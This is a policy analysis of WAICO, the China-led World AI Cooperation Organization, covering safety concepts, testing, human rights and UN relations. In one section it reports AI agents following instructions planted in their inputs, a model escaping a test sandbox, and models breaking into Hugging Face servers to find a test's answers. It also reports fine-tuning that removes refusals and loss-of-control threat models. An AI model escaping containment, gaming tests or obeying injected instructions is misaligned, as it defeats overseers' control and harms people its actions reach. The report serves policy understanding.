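WAICO could make AI safer mainly by influencing which AI systems its members buy and how they test them, since no known provision of the Agreement limits what anyone may build. It has announced very few of the steps needed to do this. Its goal is also unclear, because "safety" in Chinese policy covers at least three different concerns.

### Three meanings of safety

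The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for loss of human control, misuse, accidents and political content.

Loss of control means that an advanced AI system pursues goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. China's cyberspace regulator published a safety framework in September 2024 that did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for power. Its 2025 version added a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A newer framework warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress, writes Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

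Misuse and accidents are more familiar risks. A criminal might use a model to write malware, or a hospital system might misread a scan. In May 2026 the same regulator and other Chinese agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must be able to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions.

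Content control means stopping AI from producing or spreading material that the authorities consider a threat to political or social order. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI, including one to the country's political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). Thorbecke argues in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that people using AI to tear society apart is a more immediate fear for Beijing than rogue agents.

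The official summaries of the Agreement contain little about AI safety, standards or rights. Xi (2026) was more specific in his July speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*.

| Meaning | The Agreement, as officials summarize it | Xi's speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of human control | No mention | AI "always under human control"; measures to "forestall loss of control" |
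| Misuse and accidents | At most, the general aim of "safe" AI | Laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent "abuses and malicious use" |
| Content and social stability | No mention | No direct mention, though "secure and controllable" could include it |

Xi said countries should put the laws, monitoring and emergency systems in place, and gave WAICO no role in them. He mentioned the organization later, when discussing development and the Global South.

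Analysts disagree about what Xi meant by control. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, calls the speech his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that China's leaders necessarily share Western safety researchers' fear that a superintelligent system could end up with the wrong goals. Chatham House argues that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

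Both can be right. A warning about software that copies itself is plainly about safety, not censorship, but the agency that oversaw the framework also polices China's internet. A government that copied all of China's safety practices could import censorship along with the safety measures.

### How a body without binding rules can change practice

Suppose Kenya and Tanzania both want a chatbot that advises nurses on drug doses in Swahili. WAICO could make a bad one hard to sell, though it couldn't forbid it.

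It would first need a common test. Doctors and engineers from several countries could write a thousand questions with known answers, add attempts to trick the chatbot into giving dangerous advice, and agree on a pass mark. Few health ministries could afford to do this alone, and developers would rather take one shared test than a different one for each country.

A technical standard would then specify how to run the test and report the results, so that a pass in Nairobi meant the same as a pass in Dar es Salaam. Such standards are voluntary, but under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. If other countries accepted WAICO's documents as international standards, the organization could influence regulation well beyond its membership. It would have to draft them openly and by consensus to have a good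 claim to that status.

Training spreads the standard because an official who learned one test on a course in Shanghai will probably use that familiar test at home. Ministries can enforce the test through procurement by requiring developers to pass it to win a contract. If a chatbot in Mombasa confuses milligrams with micrograms, Kenya can report the incident so that other members check their own systems and the testers add the mistake to the next version of the test.

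Standards are the only one of these five means that any source places in WAICO's remit. RCC lists harmonizing them among WAICO's functions, and Xi called for closer coordination on them but did not name a body to do it. China has promised training, but in its own name rather than WAICO's, and not specifically on safety. The work plan Xinhua published in July includes sharing best practices and matching countries with suppliers, and the matching could lead to purchases. No one has announced a common safety test, a purchasing rule or an incident system for WAICO.

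Standards can matter a great deal to countries that lack the staff to write their own. Companies that draft a standard can write it to fit products they already sell. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese companies such as ZTE and Dahua were drafting facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many African governments adopt as policy.

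Veronika Blablová suggests in the CEIAS collection that norms could spread through Chinese infrastructure and models rather than through documents. A ministry that builds a service on a Chinese model starts with that model's defaults for which questions to answer and which to refuse.

### How safe are the leading Chinese models?

The best-known test of 2025 came from Cisco, the American networking company, and the University of Pennsylvania. In January they took fifty random requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and applied an automated jailbreak, which rewords requests to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them. The jailbreak worked 26 percent of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview, 86 percent on GPT-4o and 96 percent on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. R1 was very weak by this measure, but not much weaker than some popular American models of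 the time.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found a much larger gap that September. DeepSeek's updated R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. CAISI also gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely to follow those instructions as agents on American frontier models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

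CAISI isn't neutral, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its results to warn against relying on foreign AI. But the test design is clear enough for others to repeat. The American models in its report included gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so openness probably doesn't fully explain the results.

Chinese evaluators have asked different questions. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models for severe risks, using a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. These results are compatible with CAISI's, because a model can be easy to jailbreak without being capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

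In 2026, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, on a Moonshot AI model older than Kimi K3. K2.5 refused fewer requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. The researchers also spent less than $500 on computing to fine-tune the model, which lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 100 percent to 5 percent. Such fine-tuning works on open-weight models from any country.

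There is less evidence on K3 itself. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 it got around a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model during tests, at Britain's AI Security Institute. A failure rate can't be calculated from a single escape, and American systems have done worse outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of a hacking test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the test's answers.

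*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, blames light American regulation for that break-in. But models that refuse fewer requests can help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful for the work.

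### Could WAICO raise testing standards?

Blablová suggests that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese and other models. The members have more interest in this than their politics might suggest. Most of them, apart from China, are potential customers for advanced models and lose nothing if a supplier has to fix its product before selling it. Chinese companies that want those customers would have a commercial reason to pass the tests.

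China also has people who could do the work. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders present as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself. Several of its member institutions did, including the Shanghai laboratory. Their tests ranged from whether a model would harm China's national image to whether it could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear.

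That range is a problem for an international test. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, chatbot developers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power. Developers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95 percent of them.

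A Brazilian ministry that adopted the whole document would get useful checks on discrimination and privacy along with censorship designed for China. WAICO would probably have to drop the political questions, because its members include competitive democracies and one-party states, and they would not agree on which opinions a chatbot should refuse to express.

A certificate can guarantee less about an open-weight model, because it covers only the version the developer released. The experiment with K2.5 shows how cheaply someone can remove a model's refusals afterwards. It would make more sense to test what these models can do without their safeguards, and to do so before release, because nobody can recall the copies. Kendra Schaefer, also in the DigiChina forum, expects China to step up pre-release testing at home, and WAICO could ask to see the results.

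A harder problem is that China would host the organization and probably supply much of its expertise and money while Chinese companies took the test. Xinhua has also promised that membership won't bring "unnecessary" restrictions on AI development, and a developer could call almost any demanding test unnecessary. Blablová's suggestion is plausible for ordinary products such as medical chatbots, where buyers can check the results themselves. For frontier models, it would need outside testers and a commitment to publish failed results, and no official has offered either.

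### Cyber sovereignty and human rights

Michael Caster, who leads work on China at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, objects to WAICO on human rights grounds. He argues in the CEIAS collection that China's idea of multilateralism rests on cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state decides how to govern digital technology and information on its territory. In his view, the resulting model is "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". Under that principle, a government can treat outside criticism of its surveillance or censorship as interference.

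Caster thinks WAICO could have this effect without replacing other institutions, because its members could get used to Chinese approaches and then promote them in more influential bodies. He also points to a position paper on cyber governance that China presented at the UN the same week WAICO launched. The paper defends each state's right to choose its own AI technologies, which Caster says in practice means deferring to state control of information. He is particularly troubled that Serbia, a European state, gave the organization early legitimacy.

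The Chinese reply is that no country should impose its rules on the rest. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, published on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November 2026, calls for respecting each sovereign state's right to choose a form of AI governance that suits its conditions and rejects any single regulatory template. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, the *Qiushi* essay behind that article, Qing Yuan (2026) argues that Europe and America start from the individual, while developing countries see individual rights and the public interest as a unity and give more weight to the right to develop on fair terms.

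Part of this is hard to dispute. The United States and the European Union regulate AI very differently, and that difference alone doesn't mean either is violating human rights. A poor country may reasonably put a working clinic ahead of a long compliance process designed by the EU.

But the reply defends states against other states, while human rights mostly protect people from their own state. Courts in two WAICO members have also taken a less collective view of rights than the one Qing Yuan attributes to developing countries. In 2021 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that the state had no lawful basis for bulk surveillance of communications. The same year, Kenya's High Court halted the rollout of a national digital identity card because the government had not first assessed the risks to personal data.

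The public details of the Agreement don't fully support either side. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in its summary that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include respect for human rights under Article 1. Xinhua's account adds sovereign equality, a principle from Article 2, which also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters. The summaries don't mention human rights or cyber sovereignty by name.

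Caster's objection is weak if read as a legal claim, because joining WAICO can't release a government from treaties it has already ratified. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Serbia are parties to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which China signed in 1998 but has never ratified. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024 and the WAICO Agreement in 2026, and no known provision of either stops it from honoring both.

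The objection is much stronger as a claim about practice. A WAICO course on "smart" policing could teach officials to install facial recognition without mentioning warrants, and that wouldn't break any treaty. Rights groups would have little chance to object from inside WAICO, since SESEC's account of observer status covers only non-member states and intergovernmental organizations. WAICO's first standards will be better evidence of its practice than any statement of principle. A standard for public cameras, for instance, could require a privacy assessment and a way for people to complain, or it could cover only image quality and data formats.

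### Catastrophic risk without the United States

Qing Yuan's essay of 16 November 2026 is the best evidence that WAICO's host takes the gravest risks seriously. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, they could develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage such risks alone.

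Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI development. Two months earlier, Beijing had rejected American calls to do so.

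WAICO could also help fill a gap that Qing Yuan describes in how countries handle software flaws. Countries use different rules for reporting flaws, deciding which are serious and telling others about them. In 2026, according to the essay, a flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and the lack of shared information delayed the response. A common reporting form and a secure mailing list would cost little and wouldn't require American membership.

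Chinese law could limit the sharing of security flaws, however. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and forbid people who find undisclosed flaws from giving information about them to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. Unless Beijing made an exception, other members might have to report their own flaws to an office in Shanghai while waiting for China to share its flaws.

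The remedies in the *Qiushi* article of 27 November are also cautious. It calls on countries to set safety "red lines" but names none, and it lists WAICO, alongside the UN, as a platform for aligning rules and standards. It recommends cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust for harder ones. This order is sensible for diplomats, but it would leave dangerous models until last, and nobody knows how long the early projects would take.

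The absence of the United States matters most for loss of control. US companies build the strongest models and would probably be the first to face the problems that Qing Yuan describes. WAICO would have no right to inspect those models or to be told of a near miss. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other governments found out because the companies chose to disclose it. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher, told the party newspaper 人民日报 (2026), or *People's Daily*, that keeping superintelligence safe requires an efficient international institution with the power to get things done. No official description gives WAICO that power, even over its own members.

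WAICO could do more about misuse of open-weight models, because many of the leading ones are Chinese. If it persuaded Chinese developers to test, before release, whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, every country where people download the models would benefit, including the United States. China's government could require such tests without WAICO, but a request from dozens of friendly governments would be harder to dismiss as an American attempt to hold China back.

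Washington and Beijing are discussing the most dangerous uses of AI directly. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs, who notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

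The promise extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement didn't provide for inspections either.

Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. In February 2026, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, met in Munich and discussed how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse advanced AI. This is probably the easiest catastrophic risk for the Chinese and American governments to work on together, because neither gains if a third party builds a weapon.

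WAICO could be useful after such an agreement. If the two governments agreed on a test for models that might help someone make a pathogen, WAICO could translate the test, train officials to run it and encourage its other members to require it. Most of those countries will not take part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, though their ministries and companies will run many of the models.

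## Does it support the United Nations or compete with it?

WAICO is legally separate from the United Nations, although its founding treaty directs it to promote the UN's work on AI governance. So far there is more evidence of support than of competition, but most of it is statements, because WAICO isn't operating yet. The two are most likely to interfere with each other on training and technical standards, which both want to work on.

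### Outside the UN system

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but that does not make it part of the UN. NATO's founding treaty also endorses those purposes, and NATO is separate from the UN.

A UN specialized agency, such as the World Health Organization, also has its own treaty, members and budget, but it has signed an agreement with the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. The Economic and Social Council, a UN body of 54 states, negotiates the agreement, and the General Assembly approves it. The agency then usually sends reports to the Council and coordinates its work with the rest of the UN.

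WAICO has no known agreement of this kind, but it could seek one later. The World Tourism Organization spent nearly thirty years outside the UN system before it became a specialized agency in 2003. WAICO could also ask for observer status at the General Assembly, which the International Solar Alliance obtained in 2021.

The treaty contains a looser link to the UN. Magliveras (2026), a law professor at the University of the Aegean in Greece, goes through it article by article and covers much that the official summaries omit. Under Article 3, WAICO is to promote global AI governance and "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework", and to cooperate with other international organizations. "Convergence" could mean that WAICO adapts to what governments agree at the UN, or that it tries to persuade the UN to adopt its own position.

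### The UN's two AI bodies

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Panel assesses the evidence, which governments and others discuss at the Dialogue. According to *UN AI Governance*, a guide from the British digital rights group Global Partners Digital, neither can make binding rules.

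The Panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as government delegates. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against approving them in February 2026, according to the Associated Press's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The Panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) lists members from several WAICO countries, including Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan and South Africa. The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

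The Panel published that report in July. It found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while methods for controlling them lag behind. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), summarizes these findings. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the evidence.

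At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called the Panel "fully independent". A week later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the Panel's report did not show this.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. CADE counts more than 3,000 participants and over 1,000 organizations from industry, research and civil society. The United States sent a White House adviser but no minister.

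The meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs. Governments didn't negotiate the text, and Global Partners Digital notes that this reduces its political weight. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one point of "emerging convergence" in the summary is that countries need to build capacity, not only gain access to AI. China makes much the same point about WAICO.

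The Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly's president has appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, while the Panel's mandate runs for three years.

### How WAICO compares with the others

| Body | Members | Binding force | Subject | Participants other than states |
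| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO | 38 signatories; open to all states | The treaty will bind states that ratify it; no known binding rules on AI itself | Civilian AI: capacity building, cooperation, standards | No seat; companies and individuals may give money if the Council approves |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | None | Evidence on AI's benefits, risks and effects | All members serve as individuals |
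| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | None | Governance of non-military AI | Companies, researchers and civil society can register and contribute |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to the Council's 46 members, the EU and other states | Binding on its parties once in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Civil society and industry groups observed the drafting |
| OECD work on AI | 38 OECD members; others can adopt its AI principles | None | Policy principles, data and comparison of national policies | Business, trade unions and civil society advise |
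| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | None; political declarations | First safety, later also growth and access | Companies and researchers attend, and some companies make pledges |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization in Strasbourg, separate from the EU. Its convention goes furthest legally, because it would oblige governments to protect people's rights when public authorities, or others acting for them, use AI. But Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to take effect.

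The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the G20, which includes China and Russia, based its own AI principles on it within weeks of its adoption.

AI governance already had many overlapping bodies before anyone signed the WAICO Agreement. A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next one in 2027. China signed the declarations at Bletchley and Paris. The Bletchley meeting also commissioned a regular scientific review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the latest edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the review's advisory panel. Bengio leads the review and also co-chairs a UN panel that covers many of the same topics.

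### In what sense WAICO is the first

Governments had several international bodies for AI before WAICO. The claim that WAICO is the first intergovernmental organization on AI, which also appears in the Chair's Statement reproduced by BRICS Africa Channel, could suggest otherwise.

OECD governments had agreed on AI principles seven years earlier. The Global Partnership on AI already dealt only with AI, but it had no treaty. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty in 2024 that regulates AI but doesn't create an organization. The UN's Panel and Dialogue deal only with AI and met before the signing in Shanghai, but they are part of the UN and are based on a General Assembly resolution. The Digital Cooperation Organization, a Saudi-based body whose members include Pakistan and Oman, has its own charter and works on AI among other digital subjects.

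WAICO is new because it combines a treaty of its own, states as members and AI as its only subject.

The Agreement has not yet entered into force, but it could soon. Magliveras reports that Article 15 requires only three ratifications. China and Russia have approved the treaty domestically, so it could take effect once they and one more country formally notify their consent. Xinhua added the word "global" in its headline, which describes the countries eligible to join more accurately than those that have joined.

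### What Guterres said in Shanghai

The UN published Guterres's full remarks to the Shanghai conference on 17 July, and they are more guarded about WAICO than the Chinese coverage suggests.

Guterres (2026) mentioned WAICO once in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, calling it the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which he praised as a strong message of Chinese commitment. He then turned to the Global Digital Compact, said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and added that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance".

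When Guterres spoke of "a seat at the table", he meant the Dialogue, the UN's own forum, which had met eleven days earlier. Xinhua's report on the founding of WAICO ends the quotation at those words and leaves out his sentence about the Dialogue, so most readers would assume he meant WAICO.

He also asked his audience to support two UN projects that resemble what China has promised through WAICO. One is a network of centers for AI capacity building, for which more than twenty countries, including China, had already nominated institutions. The other is a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries, on which he said he would soon make recommendations. He called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". He wanted AI governance to be inclusive, based on international law and "networked", which leaves room for WAICO but doesn't put it at the center.

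China's account of Guterres's private meeting with Foreign Minister Wang Yi is much warmer than his public speech. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), Guterres "fully endorses" the proposals in Xi's speech and says the UN is ready to support WAICO in playing an important role. He may well have said something similar, since people are often more generous in private. But this is the host's paraphrase, so the public speech is a safer guide to the UN's position.

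Guterres's presence at the signing and the conference shows that the UN's leadership was willing to be associated with WAICO and didn't treat it as a threat. His attendance doesn't commit the UN's members to anything or create a legal tie, which would require action by the Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will decide how closely the UN Secretariat works with WAICO.

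### Why it might help the UN

Wang told Guterres that one of WAICO's three purposes was to support the UN in playing its "primary role" in AI. The practical argument for this is that the UN's two AI bodies produce reports and hold discussions, while WAICO is meant to carry out projects.

It would also have its own income. Magliveras writes that under Article 9, members pay yearly dues on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and adjustable for a country's level of development. WAICO can also accept donations from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and earn money from projects. If the Panel found that hospitals in poor countries lacked good local data, for example, WAICO could pay to collect it.

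Supporters can also point to the countries that other groups leave out. Global Partners Digital, which has no stake in WAICO, complains that frameworks from the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe apply to small groups of states, while people in the Global South are among those most exposed to harm from AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives (cited in Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

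Most of WAICO's members come from that group. Of its 37 identified signatories, only nine appear to have taken part in any of the seven initiatives: Brazil, China, Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa. For countries such as Laos and Togo, WAICO is a new way to take part in international AI governance.

This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the Dialogue has since given every UN member a seat. The Dialogue takes no decisions, however, while WAICO's Council will decide on budgets and projects. According to Magliveras, the Council must first seek consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. China has no veto in his account of these rules.

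### Why it might divide governance

The argument that WAICO competes with the United Nations starts with China's role in creating it. Magliveras calls it multilateral in nature but "devised and so far executed by one state", and Tanner and colleagues see it as part of a Chinese ambition to build an "alternative institutional structure". Thome sees the launch as part of a non-Western order that Beijing is offering the Global South.

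The low threshold for entry into force makes this concern more serious. A quorum in the Council is two-thirds of the members. If WAICO began with China, Russia and one other country, China and Russia could hold a valid meeting without the third and pass decisions on rules of procedure or the first budget. Members that ratified later could change those decisions, but they would need a two-thirds majority if China objected. If all 38 signatories became members, it would take at least 18 of them to carry a vote.

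A second venue also takes up small governments' time and money. A ministry with three people working on AI can't follow technical talks in Shanghai, Geneva and New York equally well, and would probably attend the ones where someone else pays for travel. If WAICO and a UN agency then wrote different standards for the same kind of system, developers would have to meet both or choose one market.

WAICO's members might also agree on positions in Shanghai and take them to the UN as a bloc. In May 2026 Basu, the Carnegie essayist, suggested that China would use WAICO to influence UN discussions. Magliveras thinks that if WAICO managed to produce binding rules, the UN could hardly ignore them when drafting its own. Only governments would make those rules. Companies could help fund WAICO but would have no seat, and neither would the rights groups that object to China's approach, although both could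 take part in Geneva.

### What governments have done since July

If WAICO complements the UN, its members are likely to support the Panel and the Dialogue, contribute to UN programs and bring WAICO's work to UN meetings. If it divides governance, they are likely to vote together, move work from the UN to Shanghai and make other governments less willing to agree on common texts.

China's statements fit the first prediction. The Chair's Statement supports both UN bodies and warns about the "fragmentation" of AI governance, even though China was founding another organization that week. China has also nominated a center to the UN's capacity-building network, which requires little of China but puts a Chinese institution into a UN program.

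Governments generally remain interested in discussing AI at the UN. In the General Assembly's yearly debate in September, 128 of 194 delegations raised it, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

The best test so far is a late-November vote in the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all UN members deal with economic and development questions. Russia, which had accepted the WAICO Agreement a week earlier, submitted a draft resolution on AI, and the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, reports 42, citing Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov.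 The UN's count is probably right.

The draft supports the Panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's central coordinating role. A government trying to move AI governance to Shanghai would have had little reason to write it. But the draft also shares themes with WAICO or with China. It covers technology transfer and "digital sovereignty", and its first version gave so much attention to open source that other delegations complained.

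Opponents accused Russia of setting up parallel negotiations, but their complaint was not about WAICO. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had begun. That process was most likely the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. The United States said the text favored particular technologies, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), however, Chumakov says Western countries used pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology and development aid.

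The vote offers little evidence of a WAICO bloc. Zambia, a founding member that leads the UN's capacity-building group with China, abstained because poor countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the second Dialogue. At least 42 of the 79 votes in favor came from outside WAICO, including Mexico's. EconoTimes doesn't report how China or most other members voted, so a full list could still show that most WAICO members voted the same way.

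It is hard to blame WAICO for the split, because the United States opposed the Panel in February, five months before the signing. It also voted against a resolution on military AI in late 2025, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology", and Russia voted the same way, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Recorded votes have also become normal in the Second Committee, which held them on twelve of the thirteen texts it approved in that November session. But only three countries opposed the trade resolution, so the 57 votes against the AI draft show real disagreement. Russia's authorship probably explains some of those votes, because many Western governments have been reluctant to support Russian initiatives since the invasion of Ukraine. By contrast, China's AI resolution in 2024 passed without a vote.

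Other countries are also considering new institutions. In September, Finland and Norway led a 22-country declaration at the UN that called for mandatory tests of frontier AI before release and raised the possibility of an oversight body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Mills reports that China, the United States and Britain declined to sign. He doesn't give China's reason, and it may have objected to the drafting or the sponsors. But the declaration said AI must remain under human control, as Xi had said in July, so China's support for a central UN role may not extend to a body with powers of inspection.

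The General Assembly is due to vote on Russia's draft in December. Its decision on whether the Dialogue continues after May 2027 will probably matter more for WAICO. If governments let the Dialogue lapse, WAICO could become the main permanent forum on AI for many developing countries without having to outcompete the UN.

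## What does China gain, and what do its earlier organizations suggest?

China stands to gain diplomatic support, influence over technical standards, customers for its AI companies, a political response to American chip controls, and prestige for Shanghai. WAICO hasn't started work, so for now the best way to judge these gains is to look at how they could come about and how two earlier Chinese projects, a development bank in Beijing and a mediation body in Hong Kong, have done.

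### Diplomatic support

Veronika Blablová argues in the CEIAS collection that WAICO may help China more by building "a standing constituency for its UN positions" than by shaping principles. Routine contact would build this constituency. The treaty provides for a yearly plenary session of the Council, where officials from up to 38 countries could agree on positions before UN votes.

China found more than 140 sponsors for its 2024 resolution without such an organization, so the extra support would matter most on questions that divide developing countries. One example, from Michael Caster in the same collection, is China's preference for the government-controlled parts of the Global Digital Compact over the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society also take part. A member whose officials had discussed this issue in Shanghai might be more willing to back China on it, but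 no recorded vote shows this yet.

### Standards that fit Chinese products

According to Magliveras, Article 3 of the treaty gives WAICO the job of aligning and coordinating members' AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, but Chinese publicity since July has hardly mentioned technical standards.

China would benefit if members chose specifications that Chinese companies already meet. A Chinese supplier could then sell the same system in Jakarta and Dakar with few changes, while a foreign rival would have to pay to adapt its own. The other members have almost two billion people in total, but many are poor, so the market is much smaller than one would expect from the population.

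Graylin, who visited Shanghai for the July conference, thinks China wants to use WAICO to set standards and create dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding. But he expects WAICO to end up doing much the same work as the fund for AI that Guterres has proposed. His prediction about WAICO's work has better support so far than his view of China's intentions, since nobody has published a draft WAICO standard. Several people he met in Shanghai favored an international standard for testing AI safety, but they had in mind a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, perhaps linked to the UN.

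### Customers for models and infrastructure

Article 3 also gives WAICO the task of matching supply with demand among its members. China has advanced models and large cloud companies, and it makes its own AI chips, so its companies would be the natural suppliers in many of these matches even if WAICO treated every member's companies alike.

In *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, an analysis for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Vaknin (2026) explains how a first sale could lead to more. Users build applications on a Chinese model and train their staff to work with it, so switching suppliers becomes more expensive. Over time, it would become harder to sell Western products in markets where Chinese models were already common.

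This argument is more convincing for data centers than for models. Developers often reach competing models through nearly identical software interfaces, so a ministry that kept its test questions and training examples could replace a Chinese model in weeks. Replacing a data center full of Huawei equipment would take much longer, because its software is written for Huawei's chips and its engineers know only that equipment.

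Chinese hardware is still hard to sell on its merits. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading ones, and one called them "less than H100", a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. At the July conference, Huawei showed a system that links up to 8,192 of its chips. Graylin judges that such systems help with training but do much less to lower the cost of each answer, and answers are what most foreign customers would be paying for.

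### A reply to chip controls

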